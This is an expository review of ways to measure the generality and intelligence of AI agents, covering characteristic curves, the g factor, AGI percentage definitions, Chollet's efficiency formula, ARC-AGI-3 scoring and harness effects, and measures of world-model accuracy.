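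The clearest specialists appeared in the letter series task, where subjects had to continue a sequence of letters or fill in a missing one. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached capabilities between 11 and 12 but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of that type but failed simple series of other types.

In the object recognition test, subjects saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. Humans had the highest capability and generality. The correlation of 0.92 between capability and generality is weak evidence of a general connection, because the pictures covered a narrow range of difficulty and the data pooled many subjects into each group. The researchers suspect that the test's design produced the correlation.

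The rats had to tell a new odour from those they had already smelled, with up to 72 odours in a session. For most of the rats, the success rate changed little as the number of odours grew. A common scoring method counts correct answers in a row from the start, which assumes instead that a rat succeeds until its memory is full and fails after that.

This result may mean that the rats' memory is patchy or that the number of odours is a poor measure of the task's difficulty, and γ cannot distinguish between the two. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe the mean γ as a sign of how much of a population's behaviour the difficulty measure explains. A low value can therefore result from a poor difficulty measure, in which case the agents may be more general than the value suggests.

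The classifiers are programs that assign 150 iris flowers to three species. Hernández-Orallo's notes, published with the code, list 473 classifiers, and the paper analyses 419 after removing those with an accuracy below 0.35. Removing these may have raised the average.

Across the experiments, more capable agents were usually at least as general as less capable ones. The one notable exception, the correlation of −0.32, disappeared when the researchers rated the same flowers by tree depth.

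### Why the g factor cannot measure one agent

Psychologists have studied general intelligence for over a century as a pattern across many people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. He attributed this to a single variable, the g factor, which researchers often estimate as the combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that g typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human tests. Critics argue that g may summarise the correlations without causing them, since tests that draw on overlapping mental processes would correlate anyway.

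A population can have a strong g factor even if none of its members is general. Suppose three programs score 90, 80 and 70 on arithmetic and 12, 8 and 4 on reading. The two tests correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, but every program is a specialist in arithmetic. Conversely, some participants in the maze data were highly general, although no factor explained more than about 12% of the variation.

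An agent's characteristic curve uses only that agent's results, so testing other agents does not change it as long as difficulty is defined by features of the tasks. If evaluators instead call a task hard because most agents fail it, the agent's generality depends on which other agents they tested. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues had to define difficulty the second way for chess programs and video games, where no obvious feature of a task indicates how hard it is.

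Krakauer applied the older approach to language models, treating 39 models as the people and 14 benchmarks as the tests. For the 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the variation. Much of this may reflect progress over time, because early models do badly across the benchmarks and later ones do well. Within shorter periods, on four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards.

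Krakauer interprets the fall as specialisation, with some models better at long chains of reasoning and others at recalling knowledge, but acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. Four models can differ along at most three independent factors, so the largest factor would explain at least a third of the variation even if the benchmarks had nothing in common. A rise or fall in that share also would not show whether any single model had become broader.

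### Trivial agents, near-perfect agents and rescaled difficulty

A program that solves every task up to difficulty 0.1 and nothing else has a spread of 0, so its generality is infinite. If one applies the formula literally, the same is true of a program that never solves anything. Similarly, on the letter series, the program that always answered "a" did not have the low generality of programs that always gave another letter, because "a" happened to be the answer to a few easy problems.

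Hernández-Orallo and colleagues can reply that they separated generality from capability on purpose, and that evaluators should report both. This answer is fair for the trivial program, which resembles the office assistant that handles every simple request and nothing hard. It is less convincing for an agent that solves 99% of the tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10. That agent's generality is only about 1, and its γ is 0, the same γ as for an agent that succeeds half the time at every difficulty, because both curves are flat. Adding tasks with difficulties between 10 and 20, all of which the agent fails, raises its γ to 0.99 even though the agent has not changed, so a fair test needs tasks that range from trivial to impossible.

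The curve also doesn't show which tasks an agent solves at each level of difficulty. An agent that succeeds half the time may be guessing at everything, or it may solve every task in half of all subjects and none in the rest. Both agents have a γ of 0, although the difference would matter a great deal to an employer choosing between them.

Generality depends on the choice of difficulty scale, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine. Suppose agent X solves everything up to difficulty 1 and half the tasks between 1 and 3, while agent Y solves everything up to 8 and half the tasks between 8 and 9. X's generality is 1 and Y's is 2. Replacing every difficulty h with h²/10 keeps the tasks in the same order and the scale between 0 and 10, but it raises X's generality to 2.5 and lowers Y's to about 1.2, making X the more general agent.

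Hernández-Orallo acknowledged in 2018 that rescaling difficulty changes an agent's capability, but argued that some scales make more sense than others, especially if their units can be added. A fully general agent remains so under any rescaling that keeps the tasks in order, since it still solves everything up to some point. It may not remain so under a new difficulty measure that reorders the tasks. Among the iris classifiers, rating each flower's difficulty by its neighbours made a type of decision tree the most general and a neural network the most capable. Rating difficulty by tree depth instead made a support vector machine the most general and a linear discriminant the most capable.

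### Whether evaluation needs only generality

Dhar and colleagues object to treating intelligence as a hidden trait and argue that generality is the only foundation evaluation needs. They also reject the assumption that some fixed set of tasks is representative.

They start with two models that have the same average score, but one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. The average does not distinguish them or predict how each would do if hard tasks became more common, so an evaluation also has to consider the shape of the characteristic curve. Generality, defined as the reciprocal of spread, describes this shape without relying on a fixed list of tasks or a hidden trait, so they conclude that it is both necessary and sufficient.

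The move from averages to curves is sound, but it conflicts with their own earlier definition of generality as average performance over a distribution of tasks. Their formula for spread also differs from the 2021 formula that they cite as its source. It measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty h̄:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

This gives a spread of 3.23 both to the agent that solves only tasks up to difficulty 5 and to the one that solves only tasks above 5. The average was abandoned because it could not distinguish failing easy tasks from failing hard ones, and the spread has the same problem. An agent that solves every task from 0 to 10 has a spread of 9.13, so it counts as less general than either.

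Switching to the 2021 formula would fix this, but generality alone would still not be enough. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and another that solves everything up to difficulty 9 both have infinite generality, so an evaluator needs to know their capabilities to tell them apart.

Dhar and colleagues also claim that their measure is stable when the distribution of tasks shifts. This is true if only the mix of difficulties changes, because ψ(h) is an average within each level, but not if the mix of tasks within a level changes. For example, if the agent that is perfect in half of all subjects is tested where those subjects make up 90% of the tasks at every level, its curve rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and its spread under the 2021 formula falls from 5 to 3.

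To support testing on many tasks, they present a theorem that using n tasks instead of one reduces an evaluation's error by a factor of about √n. Their proof identifies two sources of error, one that shrinks with more examples per task and one that shrinks with more tasks. It then replaces their sum with a single term that shrinks with the number of tasks times the number of examples per task. This step is invalid, because unlimited examples from ten tasks would show exactly how a model performs on those ten but leave its performance on an eleventh uncertain. The advice to use many tasks is still right, and the corrected reasoning strengthens it, because extra examples cannot replace extra tasks.

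Evaluators can compare curves without believing in a hidden trait, but they cannot easily avoid deciding which tasks are representative, because someone has to choose the tasks and rate their difficulty.

### Definitions that count human abilities

Other researchers define generality by the kinds of task a system can do, usually with humans as the standard. Their target is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of a human mind. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) separates depth, or performance on particular tasks, from breadth across tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) sort agents into five grades of generality. Grades are easy to communicate, but they only rank systems, so the step from the second grade to the third may differ in size from the step from the third to the fourth.

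Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, give AI systems a percentage score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. They score ten broad domains, worth 10% each, by adapting human tests to the narrow abilities within them.

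| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

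The scores date from October 2025 and do not cover newer models. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing what it learned from recent experience.

Each domain is worth at most 10% under this definition, so a system with superhuman mathematics and no other ability would score 10%, whereas a specialist can do well on universal intelligence if its one environment has enough weight. Because of the 10% cap, progress in a domain beyond the level of an educated adult does not raise the score.

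Because the domains are weighted equally, the weight of each ability depends on how abilities are divided into domains. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten domains with a list of human abilities that has a single entry for storing and retrieving long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues split into two domains. Merging these two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would raise GPT-5's score to about 61% and GPT-4's to about 28%, so this particular choice makes little difference.

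How the domain scores are combined matters far more. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, so a severe weakness in one area sharply lowers the overall score. GPT-4 had full marks in four areas of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture, which gives an ordinary average of 80 but a geometric mean of 6.3.

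The 6.3 figure depends on an arbitrary substitute for zero. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, and the published figure matches a calculation that replaces the zero with 0.0001 on a scale of 100. Replacing it with 1 would give about 40. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten domain scores is about 15% with the first substitute and 39% with the second, compared with an ordinary average of 57%. Penalising gaps makes sense if abilities depend on each other, but the size of the penalty here depends mostly on the substitute chosen.

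Definitions also differ on whether general intelligence needs a body. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives sensorimotor tasks half the total weight. A program that did every cognitive task perfectly but could not act physically would score 50% under that weighting, while it could score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains.

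Another difficulty is that the theory describes how abilities vary among humans. A short test of remembering digits is informative about a person because people who do well on it tend to do well on other things. It may reveal much less about a language model, whose abilities need not be correlated in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, but they still choose those abilities based on human data. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the definition does not specify whether a system passes if it succeeds only when someone prompts it. The definition does require the system to act unprompted for one narrow ability, keeping to a user's preferences over time.

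Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) combine human domains with characteristic curves in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*. They propose this method for the European Union's AI Act, which places obligations on providers of models that display "significant generality". They select four domains from a list of 14: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A language model rates how much each test question demands of each domain, so the tested model gets a separate curve for each domain. When measuring one domain at a given level, they discard questions that demand more than that level of another, so that difficult wording isn't mistaken for difficult arithmetic.

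Plotting a separate curve for each domain would show when an agent is perfect in half of all subjects and fails in the rest, if the domains match those subjects. But Burden and colleagues summarise each curve by the level at which the model succeeds half the time, which discards the curve's spread. Taken literally, this rule gives the highest possible ability to an agent that succeeds half the time at every level, and an ability of only 5 to an agent that solves everything up to level 5.

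They would also like to tie the levels to human performance, so that one person in ten can solve a task at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2, and so on. At level 5, a researcher would have to test about 100,000 people to expect one success.

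## Efficiency in learning unfamiliar tasks

Two agents can have identical characteristic curves even if one found its own solutions and the other's developers programmed them in. Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence should distinguish between them.

Chollet argues that developers who know a task in advance can make a system very skilled at it by writing in the relevant knowledge or training it on as much data as it needs. The system may still be unable to cope with anything its developers did not provide for, so high scores on known tasks, however many, do not show that it can handle an unknown one. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get a similar amount of practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled must have made better use of that knowledge and practice. Chollet calls this skill-acquisition efficiency, and it is his definition of intelligence.

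Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning is the weakest step in his argument. He shows that tests of skill miss something important, but not that intelligence consists only of what they miss. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the proposal, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet himself allows that other definitions may be valid, and intends his mainly to give researchers a goal.

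### The formula term by term

Chollet attributes intelligence to the learner, which he calls an intelligent system, and skill to the programs it generates. A skill program responds to the situations in a task. During training, the task scores each response and may give other feedback, and the system updates itself and writes a new program. During evaluation, the last program responds to new situations without further help from the system. For example, a neural network and its training algorithm together make up an intelligent system, and the trained network for one game is a skill program.

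In simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

The average runs over the scope, the set of tasks under consideration. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the score.

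The remaining terms compare program lengths. Let S be the shortest program that solves the task, and let H(S) be its length, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X as input.

- Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the initial system A₀ already supplies: P = (H(S) − H(S | A₀)) / H(S). Built-in knowledge that has nothing to do with the task costs almost nothing.
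- Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives, added up over all training steps: E = Σ (H(S | Aₜ) − H(S | Aₜ, dataₜ)) / H(S). Noise and repetition add nothing. If the system fails to absorb some information and meets it again, however, that information counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution still missing when one has both the initial system and S_train, the shortest program that does as well as possible in training: GD = H(S | S_train, A₀) / H(S).

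Chollet illustrates the last of these with labelled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. "True if above zero" is a short rule that fits both, but it fails on a later point at −0.1, whose label is true. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one labels the later point correctly. GD is high when the shortest rule that fits the training data needs a lot of rewriting to work on later data.

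### Ten trials against ten thousand

Suppose agent A learns a task in 10 trials and agent B takes 10,000 trials to reach the same level. If we count only trials, A is a thousand times more efficient.

Suppose that the solution is 1,000 bits long and that A's developers wrote 900 of those bits into it. A learns the other 100 bits at 10 per trial. B starts with nothing and learns all 1,000 at a tenth of a bit per trial. P + E is then 1 for both agents (0.9 + 0.1 for A and 0 + 1 for B), so A loses its advantage. If S_train supplies half of what each agent initially lacked, 50 bits are still missing for A and 500 for B. With ω · θ set to 1 and both agents certain to succeed, B scores ten times as high as A.

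| Agent | Trials | P | E | GD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with most of the solution built in | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, whose trials contained little information | 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, whose trials contained a lot that it failed to absorb | 10,000 | 0 | about 100 | 0.5 | about 0.005 |

Built-in knowledge lowers A's score twice, because it raises P and also reduces GD, which cannot be much larger than 1 − P.

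The last row shows that why B is slow also matters. If each trial offers about 10 bits and B takes in only a hundredth of them, most of the information is counted repeatedly, and B falls behind A after all.

One odd consequence of this formula is that poor exploration lowers an agent's score only if training ends before the agent has seen enough to solve the task. An agent chooses its own actions, and bad choices can make its trials uninformative. B could have spent 9,900 trials pressing a button that does nothing and learned everything in the other 100, and its score would still be 0.5.

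### Incomputable, subjective and indifferent to breadth

Bennett, who proposed weakness as a computable alternative, objects that Chollet's measure is incomputable and subjective. He is right that it is incomputable, since no program computes H. Chollet replies that developers can work towards a computable approximation. This is difficult because compressing a program gives an upper limit on its complexity, but P and E are differences between complexities, and upper limits on two numbers do not limit the difference between them.

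More practically, Chollet suggests comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. This works, but it replaces the formula with a controlled experiment.

Chollet agrees about the subjectivity but does not consider it a fault. He thinks people would not recognise intelligence in a system whose tasks had nothing in common with their own, so he recommends using human tasks as the scope. The choice of reference machine is also arbitrary, but it does less harm here than in universal intelligence, because an extra bit only adds to a length instead of halving a weight. If the interpreters are 100 bits long, no length in the example changes by more than 100 bits, which is a tenth of the solution's length but twice the 50 bits on which A's GD depends.

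It is also unclear which built-in abilities should count as priors. Chollet wants evaluators to control for innate knowledge but not for innate ways of learning, which he regards as part of intelligence. His formula makes no such exception, since P includes anything in the initial system that shortens the solution. He admits that the boundary is blurred and that the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could fall on either side.

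A more serious problem for a measure of generality is that the formula does not reward breadth. Chollet defines a system's scope as the valued tasks it can learn. Suppose a system can learn ten tasks and scores 0.5 on each. If it becomes able to learn ten more, at 0.1 each, its average drops to 0.3 even though it has become more general. Comparing systems only on tasks they share, as Chollet recommends, prevents the drop but gives no credit for the new tasks. An evaluator could instead fix a list of all twenty tasks in advance and count any task a system cannot learn as 0. The broader system would then score 0.3 and the narrower one 0.25.

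Chollet's measure considers only how efficiently an agent uses information. He mentions that a later version could also include computing power, time, energy and the risks of gathering experience.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring rule

Chollet's attempt at the controlled experiment was ARC, a set of grid puzzles published with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle comes with an average of 3.3 worked examples and assumes only what people may be born knowing about objects, agents, numbers and geometry. The original ARC fixes how much experience a test-taker gets, while ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, measures how much experience the test-taker uses. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning.

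ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, of which 25 are public. An agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but it is not told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. According to *Schema* (2026), successive levels of a game combine the same mechanics into harder puzzles.

If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes it in a actions, the level score is

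(h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

and an unfinished level scores 0. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The maximum requires about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and further savings earn nothing. Later levels have more weight within a game, and the final score is the average over all games. Only actions in the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves.

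The human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 has changed since launch. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, and the maximum level score was 1. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) now describes an "upper-median" human baseline and a maximum above 1. The new baseline is easier to match, so scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable.

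### How far the score measures exploration

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes exploration (learning how a game works) from execution (carrying out a plan), but the score counts both kinds of action together. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that explores for 60 actions and then wins in 20 scores 25%, the same as an agent that understands the game after 20 actions and then takes an inefficient route of 60.

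The current scoring rule penalises blind search much more than the earlier one did. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early preview of ARC-AGI-3 that ranked agents by levels completed and used the number of actions only to break ties. The time limits allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game. Under the current rule, an agent that takes a hundred times the baseline number of actions to complete a level scores 0.01% for that level.

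Some extra exploration can still raise an agent's total score. Suppose a game has three levels with weights 1, 2 and 3, and an agent takes twice the baseline number of actions on the first. It loses 12.5 of the game's 100 points. If what it learns lets it complete the third level in the baseline number of actions instead of 1.5 times that number, it gains about 28 points.

A low score does not necessarily mean that an agent explored badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports an ARC Prize analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its fourth step that one action turns a container and by its sixth that another pours paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the container before pouring. It had the information it needed but failed to combine it. The score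 cannot distinguish this failure from poor exploration, but asking the model to predict the results of its actions could have done so.

A high score does not necessarily mean that an agent explored well either, because its training may have covered the rules. After Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 5, Guanghan Ning tested it on Witness, his private set of puzzle games. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model output the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used.

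In Chollet's formula, such knowledge would increase P and reduce GD. ARC-AGI-3 does not count it, so agent A from the example, with 900 of the 1,000 bits built in, would score very well. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more prior knowledge than a test assumes should not take the test. Language models are trained on a lot of text about games, so they arguably break this rule, although this knowledge sometimes hurts their performance. For example, GPT-5.5 mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on the wrong mechanics.

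The ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic, so a single attempt shows what an action does in a given state. The benchmark therefore does not test how well an agent explores when results are noisy, as they are in the corridor, where a press can fail and an agent needs many presses to estimate the success rate.

### From 0.50% to 81.2% in nine months

The best score at launch was 0.37% in the first published results, revised to 0.50% in April. People can solve every game. The table gives results on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize reserves for its own evaluations. A harness is the software that connects a model to a game and controls what the model remembers between moves.

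| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, revised April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a short news report on results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. They deserve somewhat less confidence than the others.

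ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that Astra, using the Provider Adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that frontier models tend either to misunderstand how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as a human. It had expected machines to keep needing much more exploration than people even after they could win the games. For these models, the score therefore indicates whether they understood a game more than how quickly they learned it. The score also excludes computing costs. Astra's 62.7% took about $26,000 of computing, while the human participants received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

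ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Which system the score describes

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long conversations. This difference affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

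Under Chollet's definition, the harness is part of what the evaluator measures, because an intelligent system includes its internal state and the rule that updates this state, and the harness determines part of both. So 62.7% and 99.9% are scores for two systems that contain the same model, not for the model alone. Which score matters depends on the question. The standard harness gives every provider's model the same conditions and tests whether a model can decide for itself what to remember. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparisons with people, since the human players did not have to forget their reasoning after each move.

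OpenAI had raised this complaint in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the gain to retained reasoning and the same kind of compression. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's new score as 38.3%, ahead of Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison probably mixes two sets of games. Sol's official score was 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so 38.3% is about triple the public score, as in OpenAI's title, but five times the semi-private one.

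Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but a harness built for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, is not. His theory supports the distinction, because knowledge in a harness is prior knowledge that a developer has supplied. In a test with Duke University, which The Decoder also reports, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's makers knew and 0% on one they did not.

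The line is harder to draw for a harness that contains a method but no answers. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what they had seen, and plan with it. They report 99% on the public games using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified this, and the procedure favors high scores, because if a game scored below 80, they replayed it with the stronger model and kept the better result. But forming and testing hypotheses is a way of learning, which Chollet counts as part of intelligence and not as a prior to control for. If the result holds up on games that nobody on the team has seen, the model and harness together are an efficient learner by his definition, although some of that efficiency came from the people who designed the harness.

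## Accuracy of the agent's model of its environment

A game score is only indirect evidence of what an agent has understood, as ARC Prize's analysis of Claude Opus 4.7 showed. The fourth family of measures scores the agent's world model directly.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds that researchers use the term "world model" for learned simulators, video generators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. To score a model directly, an evaluator needs only the probability it assigns to each possible next observation.

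### Prediction error, log loss and missing information

In the corridor with five cells, pressing L works with probability 0.9. Suppose an agent's model puts this probability at 0.5.

The crudest score is prediction error, the share of outcomes the agent gets wrong when it always predicts the more likely one. It doesn't measure confidence, so a model that gives L a success rate of 0.6 scores the same as one that gives the true rate of 0.9. Both predict that every press will work, and both are wrong one time in ten.

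Log loss, measured in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to what happened, so it takes the model's confidence into account. A model that gives L a success rate of 0.5 loses 1 bit on every press. A perfect model loses 0.15 bits when the press works and 3.32 bits when it fails, an average of 0.47 bits per press. No model can do better than this in the long run, because the remaining loss comes from chance.

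Subtracting the unavoidable 0.47 bits leaves about 0.53 bits per press that come from the model's error. This difference is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the model:

D = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

Little and Sommer, in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, score a whole model by adding up this divergence over every state s and action a:

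I = Σ D(true outcomes of a in s ‖ modelled outcomes of a in s)

They call the total "missing information" and credit the idea to Pfaffelhuber. The corridor has ten combinations of cell and action. An agent that knows where each press leads, but gives every press a success rate of 0.5, is missing 0.53 bits for L and 0.03 bits for R in each cell, or 2.80 bits in total.

This measure penalizes overconfidence heavily. An agent that has seen L work ten times out of ten might conclude that L never fails. Its missing information is then infinite, because it assigns probability 0 to a failure that happens a tenth of the time. The usual remedy is to add one imaginary observation of each outcome, which gives an estimated success rate of 11/12 and reduces the divergence to 0.002 bits.

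Little and Sommer prove that Bayesian estimates such as this one have the lowest expected missing information of any estimates from the same data. The proof assumes that the agent's prior is correct, so it gives no guarantee for an agent with a wrong prior. In their simulations, they made the prior correct by giving each agent the distribution from which they had drawn its world.

### The predictable room

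These scores all depend on which predictions the evaluator tests. The always-left agent predicts its own observations well but tries only three of the corridor's ten combinations. If it treats the ten as unrelated, its missing information falls from 2.80 to 1.21 bits and stays there.

An example with two rooms makes the problem clearer. Each room has ten combinations of state and action. Each combination has one fixed result, but an agent that hasn't tried it considers two results equally likely. One agent stays in the first room, while another visits both. Each takes 100 steps and tries every combination in the rooms it visits. It has to guess the result only the first time it tries a combination, and about half of those guesses are wrong.

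| Agent | Correct predictions in 100 steps, on average | Missing information afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the first room | 95% | 10 bits |
| Visits both rooms | 90% | 0 bits |

Judged by its own history, the agent that stays has the better model. With more steps, its record approaches perfection while it still knows nothing about the next room. A test confined to an agent's own history therefore penalises the agent for entering places where it has something to learn. (Rewarding an agent for correct predictions can likewise encourage it to stay put.)

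The choice of test also affects scores for language models. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) tests how well models predict the responses of seven kinds of digital environment. The best score is 37.82 for web search and 70.10 for tool calls. The largest Qwen model averages 58.71 across the seven, just ahead of GPT-5.4's 58.25. But GPT-5.4 has the best score for tool calls, so giving tool calls enough extra weight in the average would reverse the order.

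A model can be accurate about everything it observes without having learned what actions do. Zhu distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to each action. A passive model trained on observations of the always-left agent would learn that the agent usually moves from the middle to cell −1, but this would not help an agent decide whether to press R.

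Missing information counts every combination of state and action equally, so it does not favour an agent that stays in a small part of its environment. However, Little and Sommer note that a world may contain isolated states that an agent can never reach. The measure still penalises the agent for not knowing about them. It also gives a rarely visited state the same weight as the state in which the agent spends most of its time.

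### Large errors that do not matter and small ones that do

Missing information doesn't measure how much reward an agent loses through ignorance. For example, the agent that is missing all 2.80 bits but knows the corridor's map and rewards still picks the best policy, which is to shuttle between cells 1 and 2. Its model predicts an average reward of 0.25 per step for shuttling, 0.17 for always pressing R and 0.03 for always pressing L. The true averages are 0.36, 0.20 and 0.06, so every prediction is too low, but the predictions rank the three policies correctly.

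An error that adds little to the missing information can also greatly distort the agent's estimate of its chance of survival. Suppose that pressing R at the edge of a pit sends the agent into it 1% of the time, but the risk in the agent's model is 0.1%. This error adds only 0.02 bits to the missing information. Over 100 presses, however, the agent's estimated chance of survival is about 90%, while its true chance is about 37%.

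Zhu argues that a model needs to capture only the details of its environment that its purpose requires. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies a similar idea by testing whether the evidence supports one proposed comparison between behaviours, rather than trying to certify the whole world model. The corridor agent could pass such a test comparing "shuttle" with "always left" despite its poor estimates. A measure of generality must consider more than one decision, however, because a general agent has to serve many purposes. An evaluator who wants to score only the relevant errors must first decide which purposes count.

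### A universal measure of prediction

David Gamez has proposed prediction as the basis for comparing humans, animals and machines on one scale. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, he criticises reward-based measures because they mix understanding with physical ability. For example, two agents may work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock, but only the stronger one can move it and collect the reward.

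The measure compares an agent's predictions with its own later internal states, such as sensor readings. A dog, a human and a simple robot perceive the same room very differently, so it would be unfair to test the dog on colours or the human on smells. The match between predicted probabilities p and actual probabilities q is

match = 1 − √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

A perfect prediction has a match of 1. The model that gives L a success rate of 0.5 has a match of 0.68, and the one that gives it a rate of 1 has a match of 0.77. Missing information reverses this ranking because the second model's error is infinite. Gamez's formula therefore penalizes an agent much less than missing information does for ruling out a real possibility.

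To score an agent in one environment, Gamez adds up the matches over all internal states, prediction times and distinguishable situations. He then multiplies the sum by the compressed length of the predictions divided by their uncompressed length, so that simple, repetitive predictions score lower. An agent could exploit this by adding random digits to its probabilities. Changing 0.9 to 0.9003171 hardly affects the match, but it makes the predictions much harder to compress.

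For several environments, Gamez adds the separate scores and multiplies by

(complexity of all the environments described together) / (sum of their separate complexities)

This factor is about 1/2 for two identical environments and close to 1 for two unrelated ones. It is meant to reward breadth, which neither universal intelligence nor Chollet's formula does explicitly. But it can affect how agents rank only if they face different lists of environments, because it is the same for all agents that face the same list. Suppose every agent faces a maze, a near-copy of it and an unrelated card game, each worth up to 10 points. An agent that masters both mazes gets the same total as one that masters one maze and the card game.

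Gamez tried the measure on a simulated agent in several mazes. The program first switched off the agent's learning and made it attempt every move in every location to record the true outcomes. It then switched learning back on and compared the agent's predictions with this record as the agent explored. Because the record covered every location, an agent that stayed in one corner could not get the maximum score.

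A later version in *P* (Gamez, 2025) sums the accuracy of an agent's predictions as it interacts with its "normal environment". Whether this version penalises the agent in the predictable room depends on whether the next room counts as part of its normal environment.

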